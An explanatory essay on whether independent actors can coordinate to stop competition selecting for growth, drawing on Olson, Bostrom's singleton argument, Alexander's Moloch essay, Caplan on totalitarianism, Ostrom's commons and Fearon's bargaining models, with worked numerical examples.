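# Can Many Actors Coordinate Stably Enough to Stop Competition from Selecting for Growth Above All Else?

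## What competitive drift is and what a stable outcome means

Competitive drift is a gradual change in the practices and values of the most powerful actors, caused by competition rather than by anyone's choice. States, firms or other actors that give up some of their aims to grow faster may come to own most resources, while the others copy them or shrink. Economists have studied for sixty years why groups fail to act on interests that all their members share, and evolutionary theory describes how types that multiply faster displace slower ones. Some writers on the long-term future have combined the two fields to ask whether independent actors could restrain one another for long enough to stop the drift.

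### The spread of farming

Assadi's first historical example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is the replacement of foraging by farming. Farming yields more food per area of land than foraging, so farming societies supported more people. When growing populations brought the two into conflict over land, the farmers tended to win, and over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than foragers. Jared Diamond called the transition "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody chose it. Stone Age people could not coordinate across the world, and if they could have, most would probably not have voted to end foraging.

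Recent genetic work supports the displacement half of this story, at least for Europe. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, fitted simulations of farmers and foragers to the speed at which farming spread, about a kilometre a year, and to the ancestry of 618 Neolithic individuals. The simulations matched the evidence only if fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming in any year, and if the two groups hardly ever had children together. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, also trace the start of the European transition to migrants from Anatolia and the Aegean, with more mixing in some places later. Farming spread through Europe mostly because farmers themselves spread, and only a little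 because foragers adopted it. Anatolia was different, since local foragers there did take up farming. Some people therefore chose to farm, though nobody chose for almost everyone to have to.

The evidence on health is more mixed. According to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, the move to farming generally came with a population boom and more disease, as people settled in larger groups with poor sanitation and lived close to animals, but the differences between foragers and farmers were less distinct in many regions. Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature*, compared the thigh bones of 659 ancient individuals from western Eurasia and found that Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them, with genes explaining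 at least part of the gap. Because height is only a rough guide to childhood nutrition and a poor guide to infection, the finding weakens Diamond's account but does not overturn it. Assadi's point holds either way, because it requires only that the outcome depended on which way of life could hold land, not on which one people preferred.

### What counts as an evolutionary future

Assadi calls a future evolutionary when competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A future qualifies if the world is persistently and significantly different from the one the dominant actors would have made if they could have decided its course before the competition began. A compromise that leaves every party half satisfied does not qualify, because the parties could have agreed to it. Competition that somebody sets up on purpose, such as elections or a market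 in which firms compete for customers, does not qualify either. Assadi also sets aside human extinction, although failures to cooperate contribute to many of the ways it might happen.

Such a future is not bad by definition. Evolutionary processes largely produced the present world, which contains many good things. Assadi doubts that competitive success and goodness are perfectly correlated, and so thinks it plausible that an unchosen future would fall drastically short of the best one available. Assadi leaves open how good or bad that future would be.

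Such a future might come about in two ways. If technology eventually stops changing, the practices that win under the final technology may keep winning indefinitely. Alternatively, competition may change what actors want. This is harder to undo, because people who later gain the power to stop competing will choose a future based on values that competition has already altered. Assadi gives the example of a population of digital minds that are easy to copy and modify. They become steadily better at their jobs and lose whatever does not help with the work. In an extreme version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they lose conscious experience.

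### Why groups fail to act on a shared interest

People who dislike where competition is taking them may still be unable to stop, because they face a collective action problem, in which each actor gains by doing something whose harm falls largely on the group. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" made the idea famous with the example of herdsmen on a shared pasture. Each herdsman keeps the whole gain from an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin assumed that only the state could prevent this, either by managing the resource or by dividing it into private property and enforcing the boundaries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that preserved their commons without state management or division into private property.

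The smallest version of the problem has two actors and one decision. Suppose two firms must each choose, once, between holding back and racing, with these payoffs:

| | Second firm holds back | Second firm races |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm holds back** | 3 each | 0 for the first, 5 for the second |
| **First firm races** | 5 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

If the second firm holds back, the first gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second firm races, the first gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The first firm does better by racing either way. The same is true for the second, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither firm is malicious and both understand the table perfectly, when they meet only once and have no way to bind themselves. The Stanford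 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats collective action in general as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and gives air pollution as an example. One person's exhaust makes no noticeable difference, so each person has a reason to leave it to others to keep the air clean.

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and all agree on the goal, and that the problem gets worse as the group grows. Many social scientists had assumed that groups act on their interests much as a single person would. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), a short summary for a dictionary of economics, illustrates the effect of size with simple arithmetic. A member who acts for a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, but in a group of a million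 gets only a millionth.

Suppose an actor who shows restraint gives up 15 units and produces 100 units of benefit, spread evenly over the group, including the actor. In a group of two, the actor gets 50 back and comes out ahead even if the other member does nothing. In a group of ten, it gets 10 back and loses 5. In a group of a million, it gets back a ten-thousandth of a unit and loses almost the whole 15. Yet if everyone held back, each member would receive 100 and give up 15 in a group of any size. A larger group therefore removes the individual's incentive to hold back without reducing what each member would gain if everyone did.

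Olson adds two further obstacles. First, the larger the group, the less likely it is that a few members gain enough to provide the shared benefit for everyone, or that members watch and respond to one another. Second, organising a larger group costs more, and the group must pay for communication, bargaining and staff before it gets any benefit.

Olson therefore classifies groups by size, or more exactly by how much one member's conduct matters to the others. A "privileged" group has at least one member who would bear the full burden alone. With the figures above, any group of up to six is privileged. In an "intermediate" group nobody would do that, but members notice when one of them stops contributing. Among ten actors, each defection leaves every other member 10 worse off, and they may respond by withdrawing too. A would-be defector may or may not foresee this and stay in, and Olson regarded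 the result as indeterminate. In a "latent" group no one notices a single defection. Such a group acts only under coercion or with "selective incentives", which are rewards and penalties that members receive individually according to whether they contributed. One example is a union rule that makes membership a condition of employment. By this reasoning, a handful of great powers might or might not restrain themselves, while thousands of small firms will not do so without coercion or selective incentives.

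Restraining growth has an additional difficulty, which Olson found in cartels. When firms hold down output to raise the price, a firm that stays out can sell more at the higher price, at the expense of those who cooperated. Such an agreement therefore usually needs everyone. This gives any single holdout extraordinary bargaining power, because it can demand most of the joint gain in return for joining. Every member can see this and is tempted to try it. Olson allowed that an agreement can sometimes survive one holdout, because an outsider that finds it expensive to expand can take only a limited amount from the others. Whether actors can slow down without a holdout therefore depends largely on how expensive it is for the holdout to expand.

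### Waste and selection

People often conflate two complaints about competition. One is that it wastes the competitors' resources. For example, two states may each build a huge arsenal because the other does, though both would rather keep small ones and spend the money elsewhere. This is negative-sum competition, which leaves all participants worse off than some available agreement would. The two firms in the table are another example. Every party would like the competition to end, but none can rely on the others, so better means of commitment or inspection might solve the problem.

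The other complaint concerns selection, the process by which faster-growing types of actor come to make up a larger share of the whole. Selection can happen without any waste, as long as the competitors differ. Actors who never harm one another can see their shares shift over decades because some grow faster, while identical states can ruin each other in an arms race without either gaining ground. There isn't always an agreement that everyone would prefer, because stopping selection takes something from those who are winning. The others might buy off winners who want resources for some further use, but they could hardly buy off growth-seekers, who value growth for its own sake.

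A calculation shows the process at work with no conflict in it at all. Let every actor earn 5% a year on its resources. Growers put three fifths of that back into expansion and grow at 3% a year. The rest put back two fifths, grow at 2%, and spend what is left on other things they care about. Growers start with 1% of all resources. Write s for the growers' starting share, g for their growth rate and r for everyone else's. After t years the ratio of the growers' resources to those of the rest is

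s / (1 − s) × ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^t

and the growers hold half when this ratio reaches 1, which gives

t = ln((1 − s) / s) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + r)).

With the figures above, t = ln(99) / ln(1.03 / 1.02), or about 471 years.

The shift is hard to notice at first. The growers' share rises from 1% to about 1.01% in the first year, and after a century it is still only 2.6%. Another 471 years after reaching half, they hold 99%. Starting with 0.01% instead of 1% only about doubles the time they take to reach half, to about 944 years. The slower actors lose nothing in absolute terms, and by the time the growers hold half, they own more than 11,000 times what they began with. But they have lost influence over how total resources are used, and that loss becomes material if resources run short or if the growers use their share to coerce others.

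Growth of that size could not continue forever on fixed resources, so the example is an illustration, not a forecast. The speed depends heavily on the growth rates. If growers expand at 30% a year and the rest at 20%, the same formula gives about 57 years. The world economy has never grown that fast, but Assadi points out that growth rates have changed radically between historical eras, and that some conventional economic models allow a massive acceleration if automation becomes complete.

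These numbers bear on an objection that Assadi takes seriously, which is that many modern practices persist even though they seem to put their holders at a disadvantage. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and would let them use more energy with less pollution. Part of Assadi's answer is that technology has lately changed too fast for selection to take effect. An advantage of one percentage point has to last for 471 years to take a group from 1% to half, which is longer than the time since the industrial revolution began. If technological change slowed down, advantages would last longer. If population growth pushed incomes back towards subsistence, people would have less to spare for anything that does not help them survive. Faster growth would shorten the time selection needs, but it is less clear that this would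 make drift more likely. An economy growing at 20 or 30% a year would presumably be changing its technology quickly as well, and 57 years might again be too long for any one advantage to last.

### Stable and unstable outcomes

An equilibrium is a state in which no actor gains by changing its own conduct alone. In the table, both firms racing is an equilibrium, since a firm that held back by itself would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Both firms holding back is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. In models of changing shares, an equilibrium is a state in which the shares stay constant. The growth calculation has two equilibria, one where the growers hold nothing and one where they hold everything.

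An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance and unstable if the system moves away. A world without growers is unstable because a single small grower is enough to start the process that ends with growers holding nearly everything. A world of growers is stable because a newcomer that expands at 2% among neighbours expanding at 3% shrinks towards nothing as a share of the whole. "Stable" does not mean "good", since the stable outcome may be one that almost nobody would have chosen.

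A rule that holds everyone to 2% growth a year freezes each actor's share of resources, but an actor that cheats for a while and then stops keeps the share it gained. For the system to return to where it was, those who break the rule must afterwards grow more slowly than those who keep it. Suppose penalties hold growers to 1% a year while they are rare, but weaken as growers gain resources, until at a 30% share they only cancel the growers' advantage and everyone grows at 2%. The growers' share then falls if it is below 30%, and rises until they take over if it is above. A world without growers and a world of only growers are both stable, and the 30% mark between them is an unstable equilibrium, or tipping point. Such an arrangement could absorb small violations for centuries and still fail after one large shock, such as a sudden invention that carried a single actor past the threshold.

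There are roughly four views on whether any such restraint is achievable or desirable. The first is that only a single decision-making power at the top of the world order, which Bostrom calls a singleton, could stop the drift. The second, which draws encouragement from Ostrom's work on commons, is that independent actors can restrain one another by multilateral agreement with no authority above them. The third is that actors with good values can keep pace without coordination by competing as hard as anyone now and devoting resources to their values later, once they are safe. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano and connects it with defence advantage, where resources are much easier to hold than to take. The fourth is that competition should be left to run, because its results may be better than they sound or because a power able to stop it would be more dangerous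 than the drift. The four views differ on whether restraint benefits those who practise it, whether anyone can catch cheats, whether enforcers stay honest once they have the means to enforce, and whether restraint can survive actors who want growth for its own sake.

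## The view that only a single top authority can stop the drift

Bostrom makes the fullest case for a single top authority, which he calls a singleton. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argues that competition could eliminate everything people value while producing ever more complex and intelligent forms of organisation. If evolution leads there by default, he argues, only a singleton could prevent it. He sees no strong reason to think that it does or doesn't lead there. He rejects the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has done so until now. Past progress may have been luck. Even if life had failed on 99.9% of planets, observers would see a history of success, because they exist only on the planets where life succeeded. And even if past progress was inevitable, it could still stop.

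### Bostrom's two scenarios

The first scenario begins with "uploading", a hypothetical technique for scanning a brain in fine detail and running the mind on a computer. Uploaded minds can copy themselves, and engineers eventually learn to split minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload that rents arithmetic, language and decision-making from specialists then outcompetes one that handles everything itself, because the specialists are more efficient. The economy may end up as a network of modules in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom does not mind machines replacing biological humans, but these machines would have no experiences, so nobody would benefit from the great wealth they created. He accepts that whole minds might remain competitive if modules needed to fit one another very closely, but he sees no compelling reason to count on it.

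In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but give up most of what makes life worth living. Humour, love, games and art were compatible with survival in the human past, but the future might reward only drab, repetitive work on "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Play and art might survive as signals, as a peacock's tail signals health. Bostrom doubts this for three reasons. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads need not reproduce sexually. Auditors could check a mind's qualities with fewer resources than any display would take to show them, just as lenders rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches. And some signals are pure waste, as when Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their own wealth in ceremonies.

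### Why the present is a poor guide

Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs. Hardly anyone does this, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that human desires evolved under older conditions and have not yet adapted to present ones. If technology and social organisation stopped changing, those desires probably would adapt, through genes or, faster, through culture. The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, already average nine children per woman.

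Biology also slows population growth, since a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes well over a decade to mature. These two limits have let the economy outgrow the population, which is why average incomes have risen. An upload needs no childhood and can copy itself almost at once. At one doubling a week, a single upload would have about 4.5 quadrillion copies after a year, if there were enough computers to run them. No economy could keep up, because even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would add resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, while unchecked copying grows exponentially. Without limits on copying, incomes would fall to roughly the cost of staying in operation, leaving minds with nothing to spend on anything else.

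### Preventing the fitter types or taxing them

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they remain conscious and keep interests outside work. Such agents could lose in two ways. Their rivals might take their resources until they died out, or they might survive without falling in number while their share of the total shrank towards nothing, like the slower actors in the growth calculation. Bostrom considers even the second outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

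One remedy is to stop the fitter types from appearing. Software can catch copying errors by checking each copy against the original. But new types also arise when minds combine modules, acquire new abilities, learn or simply grow up, and preventing this would require a ban on nearly all change. Besides, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. Prevention can therefore only supplement other measures, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

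The other remedy is to change the conditions so that the fitter types lose their advantage. A ban on outsourcing would do this, but it would be very inefficient, because outsourcing is by assumption the best way to do many jobs. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it is most valuable. He does not aim to eliminate the other types, since property-owning robots without feelings, for instance, might reduce the eudaemonic agents' share and still leave them with more in total.

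The growth calculation shows how large such a tax might be. Growers earned 5% a year and reinvested three fifths of it, so they grew at 3% while everyone else grew at 2%. If they still reinvest three fifths of their after-tax earnings, a tax of one third cuts their growth to 2% and keeps each group's share of resources constant. The rate can be lower if the slower actors receive the revenue, because the subsidy speeds up their growth. When growers hold half of all resources, a 20% tax is enough, and both groups grow at 2.4%. But growers may respond to the tax by spending less on other things. If they reinvest all their after-tax earnings, holding their growth to 2% requires a 60% tax.

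It may seem that no government needs to do any of this, since people who value eudaemonic lives can spend their own money on living them. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would be enough:

- **Property rights may fail.** Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob the others in a coup or, more subtly, influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Even perfect enforcement would not protect resources in space that nobody owns yet.
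- **Values may not last.** Eudaemonic agents may change their minds or have descendants who want other things. Unless at least as many converts come the other way, the type dwindles.
- **The survival of eudaemonic life is a public good.** People who want such life to exist in the distant future form one of Olson's latent groups, so each leaves it to others to pay.

### Selection at the next level up

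A tax needs a government to collect it, and Bostrom argues that an ordinary government would not be enough. A country that taxes its most productive activities grows more slowly than one that does not. It may control selection among its own citizens, but "evolutionary selection would simply reemerge at a higher level", among countries. Countries that pursue only output outgrow the others, and in the long run a country that protects eudaemonic life becomes marginal, disappears or gives up the policy.

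Suppose two powers start with equal resources. One taxes its growers and holds everyone to 2% growth a year, while the other is made up entirely of growers and expands at 3%. Even if the restrained power's domestic policy works perfectly, its share of their combined resources falls to 27% after a century, 12% after two centuries, and 1% after 471 years. Bostrom adds that governments may abandon restraint early if they foresee that they will fall behind. Restraint could then disappear long before selection had much effect on each power's share.

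A singleton has no rivals, so there is no higher level of competition in which restraint could hurt it. This is its only advantage over a well-run country, and it depends on two assumptions.

One assumption is that restraint slows growth. Bostrom builds this in by considering only policies that fail to maximize a power's total productivity. But many restraints don't lower productivity. A law that ends a ruinous contest between firms can raise national output, and rested workers may produce more than exhausted ones. A country with such rules would gain on its rivals. The argument therefore applies only to values that reduce growth, and nobody knows how much of what people care about would do so once minds can be redesigned.

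The other assumption is that rivals can use their advantage. The restrained power in the example loses share but never gets poorer, so to destroy it or make it change course, its rivals would have to conquer it, threaten it or cut it off from something it needs. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could hold off stronger rivals forever, but gives a reason they might survive. A war over resources would probably be fought between mixed alliances, rather than between the eudaemonic agents and everyone else. If minds could prove that they had committed themselves permanently, some eudaemonic agents could bargain their way into the winning side and be safe from then on, so efficiency alone would not decide who survives. Bostrom replies that the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and that war is a destructive and risky way to get one.

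If rivals cannot take what others hold, a slower power loses only the unclaimed resources that faster rivals claim first. A community that wants the universe to contain as many good lives as possible would still lose nearly everything it hoped for, while one that only wants to continue its own way of life would lose little.

### How much the word "singleton" covers

The winning alliance counts as a singleton because Bostrom uses the word very broadly. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as having a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world government, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of leading powers could qualify. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, Bostrom would count them as one agency.

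Bostrom's broadest example of a singleton is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code tells its followers to favor other followers. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check on one another, the rest have a selfish reason to join. If the code is detailed enough to produce coordinated action across the world, it counts as a singleton, even though it has no capital, army or ruler.

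People who think independent actors can restrain one another by agreement often have in mind something close to Bostrom's single top authority, so their dispute with him is partly about words. Assadi treats world government and strong multilateral coordination as separate ways to avoid an unchosen future, but admits the boundary between them may be fuzzy. Assadi is unsure whether the United States, a loose confederation from 1781 to 1789, was then one state or many under Max Weber's definition, which depends on who holds the monopoly of legitimate force. The same doubt would arise about a worldwide confederation.

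Bostrom and defenders of agreements still disagree about how secure the arrangement has to be. States can usually leave a treaty, so it holds only as long as they prefer to stay, whereas a singleton must be able to defeat any challenge, including one from its own members. Bostrom thinks anything weaker would let selection start again, because sooner or later some member would gain by breaking away. Defenders of agreements think states that keep their own armies and their freedom to leave can still make breaking away unprofitable, generation after generation. A better definition would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what would happen.

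### Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch"

Most people who know this argument met it in Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, takes the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem and uses it for the force that makes people sacrifice what they value to compete. The essay gives fourteen examples, including arms races, cancer and fish farmers who pollute the lake they share. In another, rats reach an island full of food and have time to make art, until their numbers grow and the rats that spend all their time searching for food replace the artists. Alexander also makes Bostrom's point about higher levels, that a society that walls itself off from competition must fall behind, join in, or spend more and more on the wall. His solution is a superintelligent AI with human values, strong enough to suppress all competition permanently. *When Does Competition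 Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk about worlds with trillions of AIs, counts the essay among the foundational works on the subject.

The essay is less careful than Bostrom's paper. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that the essay does not adequately separate negative-sum competition from competition that some values are bound to lose. The essay's examples include both arms races, which hurt everyone in them, and foraging rats, which win their competition.

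The distinction also helps in judging the replies to Alexander. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the traps are much weaker if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. This answers free riding well, since a little goodwill can keep people contributing. It answers selection less well, because actors who spend part of their income on others grow more slowly than those who reinvest it. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Earth: A Status Report* that Alexander has no empirical or theoretical proof that competition will strip away everything people value. This is fair, and Bostrom does not claim to have such proof either. Hanson also expects a world government to decay, which would make it worse than the problem it was meant to solve.

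### The objection from permanent tyranny

Alexander concedes that a power able to end every destructive competition might turn out to be another Stalin. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this danger is reason enough to reject such a power. Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book Bostrom co-edited, is about governments that try to remake human nature by force. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

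None of the main totalitarian regimes stayed at its worst for long. In a summary of the chapter for Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, that China moved towards a market economy after Mao, and that the Nazis lost the war within thirteen years of taking power. Caplan asks whether this was luck, and argues that succession is part of the explanation. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the one before. But while freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn weakens their faith. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to learn from or fall behind. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything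 that solves the problem of succession.

Caplan and Bostrom describe the same mechanism. Competition between states puts a government at a disadvantage if it is kinder than its rivals, or if it is too brutal or closed to keep up with them. A singleton has no rivals, so it faces neither disadvantage.

In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand years or more, though he admitted to a lot of guesswork. This estimate allows for the possibility that no world government forms, so the risk if one is created must be higher. For example, if the chance of a world government forming in that period were 25%, the chance of it becoming a lasting tyranny would be 20%.

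The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving elsewhere. On the other side, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* stresses that a would-be permanent tyranny must first dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. No past regime has come close. But a tyrant who captured an existing world government would be spared much of that work.

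Bostrom concedes much of this. He ends the 2004 paper by granting that a singleton might make a permanent, global and oppressive regime more likely, and he leaves open which policies to support now. *What is a Singleton?* describes the danger as having all the eggs in one basket. When one state among many goes bad, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and better-run societies give its reformers a model. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Bostrom replies that a singleton need not resemble a large bureaucracy. It could be democratic, or do little beyond guaranteeing security, and a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it as a safeguard.

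The reply shows that a singleton could be tolerable, but not that it would stay so. The variety would exist only with the singleton's permission, and a singleton that turned bad could withdraw it. Even a minimal one would need to detect and stop any group anywhere that tried to outgrow the rest. The problem is worse because a singleton must be close to permanent to do what Bostrom wants. Assadi notes that a world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life, and selection could shape the remainder. Assadi suggests that leaders who do not age, or AI systems whose goals never change, could keep a civilisation's values fixed for long enough. Either would also solve the succession problem that Caplan thinks has ended totalitarian regimes so far.

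## The view that agreements among independent actors can be enough

Because a singleton could become a permanent tyranny, some people who worry about competitive drift would rather stop it through agreements among actors who stay independent. Assadi suggests that promoting such agreements may be more promising than promoting a world government. The actors don't have to be unselfish, but the agreement must make each of them better off holding back as long as the others do, with no authority above them.

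### Three barriers and a lower bound

Assadi identifies three possible barriers to drift. A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but that almost nobody wants. Under strong multilateral coordination, states could impose the same ban on one another. With a strong defence advantage, slower-growing actors could ignore their rivals. Assadi finds it difficult to see what else could prevent an evolutionary future, and derives a lower bound on its probability:

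P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence advantage, given neither of the other two)

If someone puts these three probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50%, the bound is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. Assadi uses the formula to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger, and doesn't defend any particular numbers. To bring the bound below 1%, a person could be more than 99% sure that one of the barriers will exist, or 79% sure of each barrier in turn, given that the earlier ones are missing.

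The bound holds only if drift is certain when all three barriers are missing. It may not be, for example if technology keeps changing too fast for selection to take effect. If a world without barriers has a 50% chance of drifting, the 21% falls to 10.5%. The 21% also depends on humanity surviving and keeping control of its AI systems. A 10% chance that it doesn't would by itself lower the 21% to about 19%.

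The second and third probabilities are conditional, so multiplying separate estimates for each barrier would be a mistake. States too suspicious to form a world government may also be too suspicious to keep agreements, which would raise the second probability. A defence advantage makes world conquest harder, so it is more likely to exist in a world without a single government, which would lower the third probability.

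The true probability could also be far above the bound, because a barrier can exist and still fail. A world government might choose not to limit competition, and states might coordinate well for a century and then stop. An agreement that lapses may only delay the drift, but the formula has no term for how long a barrier lasts.

### Ostrom's answer to Hardin

Hardin thought only the state could save a shared pasture. Ostrom's best-known counterexample is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where unrestrained competition for the best spots had led to conflict, some of it violent. In the 1970s, as Assadi recounts, the fishers agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered locations, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a starting location by lot and moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at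 the good spots. The fishers monitored and enforced the agreement themselves, which took little effort because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was.

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared cases like this with commons that had failed and with others that had lasted for centuries, such as Swiss alpine meadows and Japanese village land. The book lists eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share. Some of them carry over to rival states and firms much better than others:

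| Design principle | Among rival states and firms |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Great powers know one another, but new firms can appear at any time |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Possible, though technology may change faster than a treaty |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | States negotiate their own treaties |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Works only where rivals can see what the others are doing |
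| Penalties start small and rise with repetition | Too weak if a single violation brings a lasting lead |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Courts exist, but states can often refuse their jurisdiction |
| Governments respect the users' right to make rules | States have no government above them, while competition law may forbid firms to agree |
| Large systems have several layers | National governments can police their own firms under a treaty |

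Cooperation was also easier at Alanya because the fishers lived in the same town and would deal with one another for years, so anyone who cheated risked their reputation. Rival states have fewer such ties, and their leaders may leave office before they suffer any consequences for breaking a promise. The stakes were also low at Alanya. A fisher who lost a good spot lost part of a day's catch and could respond the next day, whereas a state that falls far behind may not get another chance.

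Alanya also lay inside Turkey, so nobody there had to fear that a neighbour would raise an army and seize the whole coast. The case shows that people can govern a resource without the state running it, but it is weak evidence about actors with no state around them. The rotation ended a wasteful contest among people who wanted much the same kind of life, and it did not have to stop a faster-growing type from replacing the rest. Even under these easier conditions, Ostrom rated Alanya's institutions as fragile, unlike the Swiss and Japanese ones.

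Assadi gives two larger-scale examples: the campaign against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the protocol that routes traffic between the internet's many networks without a central authority. Getting networks to follow a routing protocol is easier than getting actors to restrain themselves, because a network that ignores the protocol mostly cuts itself off.

### Why rational rivals fail to make a deal

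States often fail to reach agreements that would benefit both sides. The political scientist James Fearon asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how this can happen if their leaders are rational. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory or power it produces. An explanation of war must therefore show what keeps them from finding a deal that both prefer to fighting, and the lack of a world government to prevent war doesn't explain this by itself.

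Suppose A and B dispute a prize that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything otherwise. War costs them c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. A can expect p − c_A from fighting and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. Both therefore prefer a peaceful split that gives A a share x whenever

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

If A has a 60% chance of winning a war against B, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, A expects 50% of the prize from war and B expects 30%. Any split that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both than war. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the two losses, so the range is wider when war would be more destructive.

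The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize is divisible. Fearon thinks few prizes are indivisible, because states can pay one another or trade concessions on other issues. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. That leaves two main obstacles to agreement.

One obstacle to agreement is private information. Suppose A believes it has an 80% chance of winning, while B believes that B has a 70% chance. A will demand at least 70% of the prize and B at least 60%, which adds up to more than the whole prize. They could try to correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each can get better terms by seeming stronger than it is. Telling the truth can also be dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's forces. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe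 claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A firm negotiating to slow a technology has similar reasons to hide how far ahead it is.

The other obstacle is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal, which can prevent one even if they know everything about each other. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to, and repeated dealings do not help, because whoever is shot will not be alive to punish the other.

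The same can happen to states when striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose war still costs each side 10% of the prize, and A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first but only 45% if B does. A will attack unless it gets at least 65% of the prize, and B will attack unless A gets at most 55%, so no split satisfies both. In general, no split prevents war if the advantage of striking first (here 30 points) exceeds the combined costs of war (here 20). Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. He thinks first-strike advantages more often worsen other causes of war by narrowing the range of splits both sides would accept.

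### How a shift in power destroys a deal

The commitment problem that matters most for competitive drift arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the prize in the first example yields a benefit every year, and both sides value each year's benefit at 90% of the year before. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance from next year on.

Once A is stronger, it can demand 90% of the prize, because B would expect only 10% from fighting. B can foresee this. If B fights now, it can expect 30% of the prize's total value. If it waits, A can offer at most the entire prize this year and 10% of it in every later year. This year accounts for a tenth of the total value, so the offer is worth 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10%, or 19%, and B does better by attacking now.

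Yet both would prefer a permanent 60–40 split to fighting this year, since A would get 60% instead of 50% and B would get 40% instead of 30%. The split fails because A cannot commit to it. From next year, A could expect 70% from a war and would no longer settle for 60%. B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear an attack by A.

In Fearon's general version, A's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂ and each side discounts the future by a factor δ. If c is B's cost of war as a share of the prize's total value, B attacks when

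δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ).

With δ at 0.9, c at 10% and p₁ at 60%, any rise to 68% or more is enough.

A slower shift need not cause war, because the rising side can compensate the other for its losses as the shift proceeds. With the same costs and discounting, and two evenly matched sides, B attacks only if A's chance of winning rises by at least about 7 percentage points in a single year. In the growth calculation, where growers expand at 3% and everyone else at 2%, the growers' share of resources never rises by more than about a quarter of a percentage point in a year. If each side's chance of winning a war matches its share of resources, the slower side would always rather concede than fight.

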